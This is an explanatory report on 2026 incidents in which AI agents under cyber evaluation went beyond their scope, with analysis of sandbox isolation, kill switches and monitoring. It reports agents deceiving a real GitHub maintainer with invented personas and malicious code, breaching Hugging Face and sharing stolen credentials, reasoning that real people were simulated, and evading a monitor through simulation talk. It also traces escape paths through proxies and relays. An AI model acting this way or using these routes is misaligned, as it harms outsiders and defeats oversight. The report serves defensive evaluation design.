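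AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), qualifies this as being to the best of AISI's knowledge. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. Strangers still had to spend time dealing with an attacker run by a government body. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

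AISI is unlikely to have staged a publicity stunt, since it sells no model and was publishing its own mistakes. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models.

### Why AISI says no agent escaped

AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. It had built the sandbox to separate the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break through it or attack those systems. The agents reached GitHub over a connection AISI had opened for them. In AISI's classification, the host isolation held and there was no network isolation.

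This is accurate, and it matters for the repair, because a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented any of this. But it should not reassure anyone outside AISI, because the maintainer faced the same malicious code whether the agent had broken out or had used a connection it was allowed to use. AISI relied on the scope of the exercise to protect outsiders, and only the agent's own judgement enforced that scope. AISI accepts this and says that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

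### The causes AISI gives

AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but they kept looking for a way to the flag, and some of their attempts involved deceiving people.

In a number of runs, AISI had also made the task harder than it intended by setting up the prompt wrongly, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. Most of the attacks by OpenAI's agents and by Claude had likewise followed failed or impossible tasks. But in some runs, agents attacked outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so correct prompts would probably have prevented only some of the attacks.

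AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Evaluators shouldn't assume this, though it was a reasonable expectation on its face, especially when they are running the evaluation partly to find out what the model will do. A model may not understand a job's limits the way a professional hired to break into a practice network does, who would not need to be told to leave strangers alone.

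AISI's most useful admission is that it did not reassess the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had decided that the benefits outweighed the danger with earlier models. Open access had been fairly safe partly because those models could do little harm with it, and that protection disappeared as models became more capable, even though no settings changed. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have restricted access here too.

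According to Out-Law, the technical report lists five possible factors, one of which is that AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. Those filters might have blocked the malicious code, but they may have been less effective against the fake identities and friendly messages, which need not look like hacking.

### Did Mythos 5 know the maintainer was real?

In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the attack with a simulated internet.

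On long tasks, software regularly condenses an agent's history into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. It contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so a mistaken belief could pass from one stage of the run to the next. They replaced these words with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

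With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays. Evidence about the victim had not stopped any attacks. This supports AISI's view that the missing instructions mattered. It also shows that instructions alone are not enough, because a 12% failure rate would be far too high on a live network.

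When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking they were simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that an AI must be running the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. It observed that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. It also argued that a designed exercise must have a way in, which assumes that the designers had planned for the way in to be an attack on the maintainer.

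Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been confused, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", and it closely resembles the bias Anthropic found in its own incidents.

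Five models from two companies frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it realised it might be in a test of its behaviour.

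As of early December 2026, METR had not published an independent review of the British case. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR, and by late October it was sharing transcripts and access for a review. This review is separate from METR's agreement with Anthropic about Anthropic's own four incidents. The detailed analyses so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. They investigated separately but discussed their findings with each other. AISI was also checking its past work for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

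### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behaviour. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server. In others it submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or payment, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

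Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the agencies. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

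Claude did not need to be especially capable to send the false tip. A model that carries out tasks on random web pages can be expected to reach forms that real people read. This was not a hacking test, so restricting internet access only in cyber evaluations would not have prevented the tip.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted the form. The police had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm, but they called the delay "unacceptable". They also reminded Anthropic that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

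The maintainer on GitHub could see that the code was suspicious, but the police had no obvious way to tell that an AI model had written the tip. Only Anthropic had the record that would show this. Its first search in July covered only cyber evaluations, so it could not have found this case.

Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whereas in July it had stopped only the cyber evaluations.

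### Realism and the people outside the test

The best argument for live access is that a misleading test can also harm outsiders. If evaluators underestimate a model, its developer may release it with inadequate safeguards, and criminals may then use it against people who never agreed to the risk. Evaluators therefore want an upper bound on what the model can do with the tools a real attacker would have.

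AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives the need to download tools as the reason for the internet access in July. That need doesn't justify a fully open connection, because an agent downloading a tool mostly needs to read from the internet. Most of the trouble came from agents that wrote to it by creating accounts, posting code, sending messages or submitting forms. Limiting agents to reading wouldn't remove all the risk, since a request for a web page can also carry an attack. But evaluators can supply the tools themselves, so the need for tools is a weak reason to let an agent contact anyone online.

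Realism is a stronger reason, since real attackers deceive people. But the maintainer had no connection with AISI's ranges, so even a successful attack on the project would not have shown that Mythos 5 could solve the challenge. Evaluators who want to measure a model's skill at deception can use volunteers or simulated targets.

Open access let AISI learn that Mythos 5 was willing to invent people and pressure a stranger. AISI could defend the test on those grounds, since it says it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. On a closed network, the model might have failed the challenge without revealing that willingness. But AISI has since shown that it can get similar evidence without involving strangers.

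Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that each gave the model a chance to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it is easier.

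Whether simulations can replace live tests depends largely on whether models behave the same way in both. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so it isn't clear how much of their improvement would carry over to the real internet. As models get better at recognising simulations, evaluators will have more reason to want live tests.

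Live tests have the opposite problem, since Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated when that suited its task. A model with a real connection may therefore not act as it would if it believed the connection was real. Internet access adds less realism than it seems to, and it still puts outsiders at risk.

An evaluator may reasonably accept a risk to its own systems, but it has no right to accept one for a volunteer programmer or a murder victim's family. It can compensate for a less realistic test, for example by assuming that a model is somewhat more capable than its score suggests, but outsiders can't prepare for a test they don't know about. Evaluators should therefore keep agents off the live internet unless they can show that a test needs it and that the people it could reach have agreed or are protected.

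AISI has moved some way towards this position. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was ready to resume most evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter network controls and live monitoring. Staff previously granted internet access by default, but AISI now expects them to justify it for each evaluation.

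## Network isolation and sandbox design

In the 2026 incidents, agents reached outsiders over existing connections: a package proxy, a link opened for downloading tools, and a link left open by mistake. Designing an isolated environment therefore starts with finding out where its connections lead.

### Connections and paths

One way to do this is to draw the environment as a graph, with a point for each system and an arrow wherever one system can send requests to another. OpenAI's research sandboxes had no direct internet access, so their graph has no arrow from the sandbox to the internet. But it does have these two:

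sandbox → package proxy → internet

These arrows form a path that an agent can follow to the end if it takes control of the proxy. A sandbox is isolated only if no path leads from it to the internet, however many systems lie in between.

To find the paths out of a sandbox, evaluators can list every system it can reach, then every system those could reach if an agent controlled them, and continue until the list stops growing. This method pessimistically assumes that an agent can take over any system it can contact. That assumption is reasonable for hacking tests, because agents have found several zero-days in one package server. OpenAI now calls indirect routes through other systems "transitive" and forbids them for high-risk runs.

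A list of permitted websites can hide a path too. Some of OpenAI's research runs could reach the web through a web cache, a server that fetches pages under central rules. On 26 May, agents used it to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and then ran a Google search through the relay:

sandbox → web cache → Hugging Face → Google

OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July breach, but it shows that any permitted site that runs visitors' programs or forwards their requests can give access to the rest of the internet.

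Paths between sandboxes matter as well. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's main message board, can all write to one server and read from it, the number of pairs that can exchange messages is:

1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400

A single shared server creates all these connections without anyone having to set up each one, and it can carry attacks as well as messages. In July an agent replaced a trusted container image (the file from which a container starts) in the package proxy's storage with its own version. This was an attempt to get its target machine to load the image, which would have let the agent run commands there. OpenAI found no sign that any machine loaded it.

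A sandbox's network rules don't block every path to the outside. Several AI developers offer web search that runs on their own servers, so a model using it reaches the internet through its developer, and the sandbox's rules have no effect. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its evaluation platform, advises evaluators to treat such a tool as network access and leave it off in high-risk tests. The agent's own output is another path out, because the controlling program has to read it. AISI has considered whether an agent could use this output to attack Inspect, the program that sends it commands.

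Even a sandbox with very few connections can reveal a lot. AISI gave an agent no outside access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and mapped part of the institute's cloud systems. Its clues included domain names in network settings and security certificates. None of this information lets an agent out, but an agent can use it to choose which systems to try.

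The graph should also include connections that don't look like network links, such as the removable drives that carried Stuxnet across an air gap and the administrator logins that NotPetya used to move between offices.

### What each layer stops

The virtual machine is the layer closest to the agent. It keeps an agent that has taken over a container's kernel from reaching the host. Containers need this protection because agents can escape from them. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in 18 test environments and found that Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its attempts, while the later Claude Mythos Preview had practically mastered the set. They did not test escapes from virtual machines, which are harder but still possible because a virtual machine shares some resources with its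 host.

Stronger isolation can make hardware unavailable and slow programs down, which helps explain why evaluators don't use it everywhere. None of the hardened sandboxes on METR's platform can use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. In one test on METR's most restricted virtual machines, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 on a less restricted type.

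Network rules at the sandbox block traffic to every destination that isn't on a list, which a virtual machine alone doesn't do. The rules fail if the agent can edit them, which may happen if they are enforced on a machine that the agent can take over. METR's most restricted virtual machines have no network card, and their web traffic goes through a proxy outside the machine, so even an agent with full control of the machine can't add to the list. But such rules can't control what a permitted server does with a request.

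Many sandboxes usually run on one cluster, a group of machines managed together. Separate firewall rules for the cluster can stop traffic that gets past the sandbox's own rules, but they don't stop an agent that can rewrite them. On 19 July, agents with administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI is introducing controls that prevent a run or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. METR acknowledges a similar remaining gap on its platform, where the program that runs an evaluation may have enough rights to change some network policies, so an agent that took over that program could loosen them.

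Supporting services, such as the package proxy, need their own restrictions because the network rules deliberately let agents reach them. Limiting the kinds of request they accept stops known abuses. On 6 July, soon after OpenAI rebuilt its proxy, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Two days later, agents got through using a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. The safest service has no route to the internet during the run, since an agent then gains much less by taking it over.

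If each run has its own credentials, a stolen login gives access to less, and operators can see which run used it and cancel it without affecting the others. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs when it rebuilt the proxy, but agents could reach parts of the rebuilt proxy without a login. Unique credentials also fail if an agent gets the key a service uses to sign them. With that key, the 19 July agents could issue themselves new administrator logins, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out.

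Separating runs keeps agents from pooling what they learn. The separation fails wherever two runs can leave data for each other, whether on a package server or, as in AISI's test, on a public website. Evaluators therefore have to clear the shared services as well as the sandboxes, or make the shared services read-only. Giving every run its own package server would separate runs more fully but would be expensive for tens of thousands of runs. A read-only copy of the packages works nearly as well.

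### Why two layers can fail as one

The case for several layers is partly arithmetic. Suppose that one layer fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The rate is invented, but we can apply it to the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search to see what it would mean for a real testing programme:

141,006 × 1/1,000 ≈ 141 failures

Now add another layer with the same failure rate, and suppose that the two fail independently:

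141,006 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.14 failures

With two layers, there would be only about a 13% chance of even one failure in the whole programme.

The gain depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose that one wrong setting can switch off both layers, and that this happens in only 1 run in 10,000. That makes it ten times rarer than a failure of either layer alone, but the result is:

141,006 × 1/10,000 ≈ 14 failures

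The shared fault causes about 100 times as many failures as the two layers would have by chance. Adding more layers that depend on the same setting would not reduce the number of these failures.

Real misconfigurations tend to affect whole exercises instead of scattered runs, which makes them worse. The four incidents at Anthropic all came from one misconfiguration. Only seven runs caused the harm that Anthropic reported, but the connection was presumably open in every run of the affected exercises, and the models didn't use it in most of them.

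The sandbox was supposed to be offline, and the prompt told the model that it was. Both protections depended on the same belief about the connection, so they failed together. Anthropic has since admitted that it was largely relying on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

The calculation also treats runs as independent, but OpenAI's agents were not, because one that found a way out could tell the others. All of them can then exploit a flaw that only one agent in a thousand would discover, so separating runs from one another also protects every other layer.

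Before counting two controls as two layers, evaluators should ask whether one wrong setting or one stolen login could disable both. Network rules at the sandbox and at the cluster pass this test only if different systems enforce them and no single account can change both. The answer can change over time. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, so it wants to test its controls continually.

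### How malware researchers let live samples run

Malware researchers had to solve a similar problem much earlier. Many wanted to observe botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from a remote controller. A hijacked computer with an unrestricted internet connection sends spam or attacks other people's computers. If researchers cut it off completely, it receives no orders and does almost nothing worth studying.

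*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a system, by then in use for six years, that gives live malware samples limited contact with the internet. Each infected machine has its own virtual network, so it can't contact the others unless the researchers allow it. All its traffic passes through a gateway. Whenever the machine opens a connection, the gateway gets instructions from a separate containment server, which can let the connection through, slow it down, block it, redirect it or rewrite its contents.

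Connections often end at a sink, a dummy server inside the system that accepts whatever arrives. A separate filter limits how many connections can go out, regardless of what the containment server allows. Welchia, one of the worms that an early version of GQ caught in 2006, had no such limit.

The researchers first run each new sample with every outgoing connection going to the sink. They look at what the sample tried to send, work out which connections fetch its orders, and allow only those, as narrowly as possible. For example, they may allow requests for one pattern of web address but not all web traffic. They repeat the process until the sample gets its orders and can do little else outside the sandbox.

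Kreibich and colleagues' 2008 study of Storm, a botnet in which some machines relayed messages, shows why they were so strict. Articles at the time often stated that these machines took no part in attacks. The researchers still let only the botnet's orders through, and in June their sink began receiving attempts to log in to other people's web servers and plant malicious code on their pages. A policy based on the published descriptions would have let those attacks through.

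In 2009 the researchers made an exception for another botnet, Waledac, and let it send a single test email to one of Google's mail servers. A public blacklist soon listed their machines, because the program's greeting to the server contained an unusual word that Google recognised as Waledac's. The message was harmless, but the researchers stopped allowing even test emails.

GQ's approach would partly suit agents. An evaluator could forward an agent's request for a software package, but send the agent to a simulated website when it tries to create an account. In AISI's July test, such a system might have let the agents download their tools while keeping their messages from GitHub's users. AISI is now building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, which is a step toward this approach.

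However, GQ is only safe if a program can't break out of its virtual machine, and evaluators can't count on that with agents. The method also depends on running the same sample repeatedly until its behaviour is familiar. A spam bot will probably keep sending spam, but an agent may try something new on its thousandth run. Blocking everything by default limits the danger, since unfamiliar connections go to the sink, but it doesn't help when the agent finds a new use for a connection that is already allowed.

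Telling good traffic from bad is harder still. Kreibich and colleagues were confident that they could run malware safely as long as they could distinguish its attacks from the commands it received. Agents are already close to the point where such distinctions fail. An agent may read documentation on GitHub and then submit malicious code to the same site, and both look like ordinary web traffic until someone inspects the contents. The researchers also called it a deficiency that GQ had no built-in way to verify that its rules did what they intended. They partly compensated by checking public blacklists for their own addresses, and evaluators could likewise use outside evidence to check their containment.

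It is also difficult to imitate real services convincingly. Some spam programs stopped working when the sink's greeting didn't match the real mail server's, so the researchers had the sink fetch the real greeting and pass it on. An agent would be much harder to fool. It might also conclude from one fake website that everything else is fake, which is dangerous if any real connection remains.

The strongest reason not to copy GQ for most tests is that it solves a problem agents don't have. A bot is useless without its remote controller, but an agent's decisions come from a model that evaluators can call from outside the sandbox, as both Inspect and METR's platform do. Evaluators can therefore cut the sandbox off from outside networks completely and still have a working agent. GQ's filtering is most useful for the few tests that need contact with outside systems.

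### The new rules on network access

OpenAI first responded with near-complete isolation. On 20 July it required all runs in the affected research environment to use small virtual machines and initially blocked all outgoing traffic from them. It later removed the package proxy from that environment.

OpenAI's permanent design allows slightly more. High-risk runs are not allowed any path to the internet, but some may use a cached web service that their tasks need. OpenAI may let other research use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. A server that only serves stored pages doesn't need an internet connection during a run, but one that also fetches live pages does. If high-risk runs share a server with research that fetches live pages, the high-risk sandbox still has a path to the internet, blocked only by the server's own rules. If those rules failed, OpenAI's additional network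 controls would have to compensate.

On 31 August, Anthropic set out rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards and asked them to commit to them. It says it also follows the rules internally. Under these rules, cyber evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Partners should keep the access keys outside the sandbox. Calling the model from outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, would remove even the API connection. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

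AISI still allows internet access in cyber evaluations if staff can justify it. This policy fits AISI's belief that some tests need realism, but leaves more to individual judgement than Anthropic's default does.

It also matters who can open a connection. On METR's platform, every sandbox starts offline, but at the standard level a task's author can give it full internet access with one line in a settings file. At the strict level, only the person setting up the evaluation can grant access, and a task configured for more access than the evaluation allows may not start. The platform also will not start a strict run if one of its protections is unavailable, unless the evaluator has explicitly accepted an exception. This is the right default because weaker isolation may go unnoticed for months, which is worse than the delay from a failed start.

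AISI had sandboxing guidelines before the incidents. It published them in 2025 with a set of tools for building sandboxes, from ordinary containers to virtual machines for high-risk tests. Under the guidelines, technical leads and the senior staff responsible are meant to choose the level of isolation for each evaluation, judging tools, host and network separately. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that an agent might accidentally damage its infrastructure.

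Choosing case by case avoids slowing down harmless tests. But a choice that suits one model can be wrong for the next, as AISI found when it left internet access open for too long. The guidelines would be safer if each decision expired when a more capable model arrived, so that somebody had to make it again.

### Checks before a run

Anthropic wants the sandbox's configuration verified before every evaluation, and misconfigurations are common enough to justify this. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems it should not have.

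The simplest check is to try to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. This would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's incidents. It would not have revealed the path through OpenAI's package proxy, because direct connections were blocked there. A proper check has to trace the connections through each supporting service. Anthropic and its partners also need to agree on who runs this check, to avoid another misunderstanding like the one with Irregular.

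Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside another sandbox. Marchand and colleagues also nested one sandbox inside another.

Their experience supports this kind of testing. While developing the benchmark, they found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. They were specialists in sandbox escapes and were building an environment to test for them, so other evaluators should expect to make similar mistakes.

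A successful escape proves that the sandbox has a hole, but failed attempts prove much less. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 independent attempts and never escapes. Its true success rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of failing every time:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Over 141,006 runs, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 420 escapes if every agent tried equally hard to escape. The real number should be lower, because most agents in an ordinary test would not be trying. Even so, the possibility of escapes at this rate is a reason to test at length, as Anthropic wants partners to do, and to keep another layer of protection even when a test finds no escapes. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, which should also catch holes that appear after the first test.

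### Solvable tasks and written scope

Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to confirm that a task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks were more likely to use methods that were not permitted. OpenAI's plan focuses on infrastructure, monitoring and training, and does not list this check, although its agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved.

Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for each of their 18 tasks, then gave it to a model to confirm that it worked in the finished environment. This is good evidence that a task can be solved, and it is practical to get when evaluators plant the weakness themselves. It is much harder to get for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where some tasks have no known exploit. Removing those tasks would make the test safer, but some of them are among the hardest and are the most informative about a very capable model. Evaluators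 could instead run them only in their most tightly isolated environment.

Anthropic's last rule for setting up a test is that the prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and state the network boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". Such an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, unlike the claim in Anthropic's earlier prompts that there was no connection.

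A written scope can also cover actions that network rules can't. In METR's words, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does". A network rule may permit a site because the agent needs to download something from it, while the prompt forbids creating an account there. Models sometimes ignore such instructions, so evaluators can't treat the prompt as a barrier, but a written scope takes very little effort to add.

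## Detecting and stopping a run

Evaluators can't be certain they have found every path out of a sandbox, so they also need to notice when an agent leaves its scope and be able to stop it. Detecting and stopping turned out to be separate problems in 2026. Anthropic took months to discover some of its incidents, while OpenAI received a warning in June but let the run continue.

### Six kinds of kill switch

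The kill switches in the older cases differ mainly in who could use them and what they had to reach. Evaluators have two more ways to stop a run, because they control the model and can check its actions.

| Kill switch | Who holds it | What it must reach | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast stop message, as at PARC | The operator | Every running copy | A copy is cut off or too damaged to respond |
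| Expiry date, as in Welchia and Stuxnet | The author, who sets it before release | Only each machine's clock | The harm comes before the date |
| Outside condition, such as WannaCry's domain | Anyone who can make the condition true | Every copy, through its own network | Something blocks the check, or somebody removes it from the code |
| Local marker, such as NotPetya's file | The administrator of each machine | Every machine, before the program arrives | The program gets there first |
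| Ending the run | The evaluator | The model and the sandbox | Nobody decides to use it |
| Blocking an action | The evaluator, through a monitor | Every action, before it takes effect | The monitor misjudges an action or never receives it |

Stop messages, expiry dates, outside conditions and local markers all work only if the program's own code checks for the signal and then quits. An agent has no such code. An evaluator can tell it in the prompt when to stop, but Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of its scope only three turns after receiving it. The evaluator can end the run without the agent's cooperation by cutting off its access to the model, because the agent then can't choose a next step.

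Evaluators already use a kind of expiry date when they limit a run's time or tokens. Such limits ended two of Anthropic's seven harmful runs, including the one in which Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package. They take little effort and work even if nobody is watching. But OpenAI let some agents work for days, and when one run ended, other agents could continue from its notes. Like Stuxnet's limit on each removable drive, a limit on each run doesn't restrict the total, which here is the time or tokens used across all runs.

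Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once on 12 July. A time limit probably doesn't explain this, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents came from two batches launched at different times, and an equal limit on each run would have ended the batches at different times. Evaluators should at least be able to tell from their records what ended a run.

The controls for ending a run also have to be out of the agents' reach. According to OpenAI, the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The agents also took over connections that other agents were using in the evaluation. A stop command sent through those systems might not have worked.

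### Who noticed, and when

Most dates in this table come from accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published. OpenAI has three rows because its staff faced a separate decision each time. Times are in UTC.

| Case | First out-of-scope act | First alert | Decision | Stop | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first proxy | 8 May | Staff saw internet access around 26 May; a tool raised an alert on 27 June | 27 June: let the run continue | 5 July: staff took the proxy offline | An OpenAI team |
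| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 8 July | None at OpenAI until 19 July; several at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | 13 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, 19 July attack | 19 July | 12:03 p.m. the same day | Stop ExploitGym | Began at 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Anthropic, four incidents | January | None during the runs | None during the runs | Every run had already ended | Outsiders for the malicious package, Anthropic's search for the rest |
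| AISI | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Stop all runs | Within an hour of the alert | AISI's security team |

Anthropic was slow to detect its incidents. Willison (2026) notes that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first reported happened in April, about three months before its review. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

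Sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. Suppose that the sample had covered a random 5% of runs. The chance that it would include at least one of the seven harmful runs is:

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

Even then, the automated review would have had to recognise the problem, and the run would have been over.

AISI was also slow to detect its agents' behaviour. The alert came from general security monitoring about three days after the first out-of-scope act. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, stopped the runs and switched off internal access to the most capable models. The person who publicly challenged the malicious code on GitHub could not have known that an evaluator was behind the account and could stop it.

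In May and June, OpenAI's problem was how people responded to warnings. The responders on 27 June had already traced the scanning to the right evaluation, so better sensors would not have helped them. Staff took the proxy offline eight days later, and only because it had crashed.

Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but the signals were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face says it has since arranged for a serious signal to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

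The day of the week may partly explain why OpenAI responded more slowly than AISI, though OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face, while AISI's came on a Tuesday morning. An agent keeps working at weekends, so an evaluator needs staff who can stop it then.

### What a delay costs

Hugging Face's records give an idea of how much agents can do while people decide. In the summary that Schneier quotes, the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered span nearly 108 hours:

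17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour

The agents take about 163 more actions if staff need an hour to stop them after an alert, and about 82 if staff need 30 minutes. Dividing the total number of actions by only the two and a half days inside Hugging Face would give about 290 an hour, which is too high because the total includes actions from the preparations.

The average also hides bursts. Using the daily counts from noze, we can compare the quietest full day, 10 July, with the busiest, 11 July:

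1,135 ÷ 24 ≈ 47 actions an hour

7,677 ÷ 24 ≈ 320 actions an hour

The same one-hour response would have left time for about 47 actions on the Friday and 320 on the Saturday. Each day presumably had shorter bursts that these figures don't show either.

On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping its runs. At 163 to 320 actions an hour, its agents would have taken roughly 900 to 1,800 actions in that time, though these were different agents and may not have worked at the same speed.

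A count of actions is only a rough guide to harm. According to OpenAI's timeline, at 4:35 a.m. on 11 July an agent uploaded the dataset that exposed Hugging Face's credentials. The attack worked three minutes later, and the credentials were on the agents' message board by 5:04 a.m. Even if the upload had set off an immediate alert, a response 30 minutes later would have come after the agents had shared the credentials.

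Responding faster also helps little when detection is slow. If AISI had stopped its runs in 30 minutes instead of an hour, it would have shortened the whole episode by less than 1%.

### Monitors that block an action

Preventing harm that happens in three minutes requires a monitor that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic built one after its July incidents. It looks for unexpected internet access and for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

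Anthropic built a similar monitor for training and changed it to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so if a model earned more by hiding an escape attempt than by not making one, training with the monitor could teach the model to hide its attempts.

Anthropic also asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout a run. They must give the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

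Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents to find out which would have caught them. It says its new blocking monitors catch this behaviour "reliably", but gives no percentage. It built them after the incidents with this behaviour in mind, so a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic tested, but only because they block hacking exercises in general. They flagged the instructions, before the model had done anything. When Anthropic tested them on the model's actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. An evaluator can't use a filter like that because it would stop the evaluation.

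Anthropic also tested the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming tool, in which a classifier can block an action before it runs. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure was low because the research model's attack looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

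Auto mode lets the agent continue after a refusal. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after one refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Ending the task, as Anthropic's new monitor does, is therefore safer than refusing one action at a time.

The most troubling result came from an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but almost none of Mythos 5's, because Mythos's talk of a simulation misled it. When the researchers removed Mythos's chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos's actions too.

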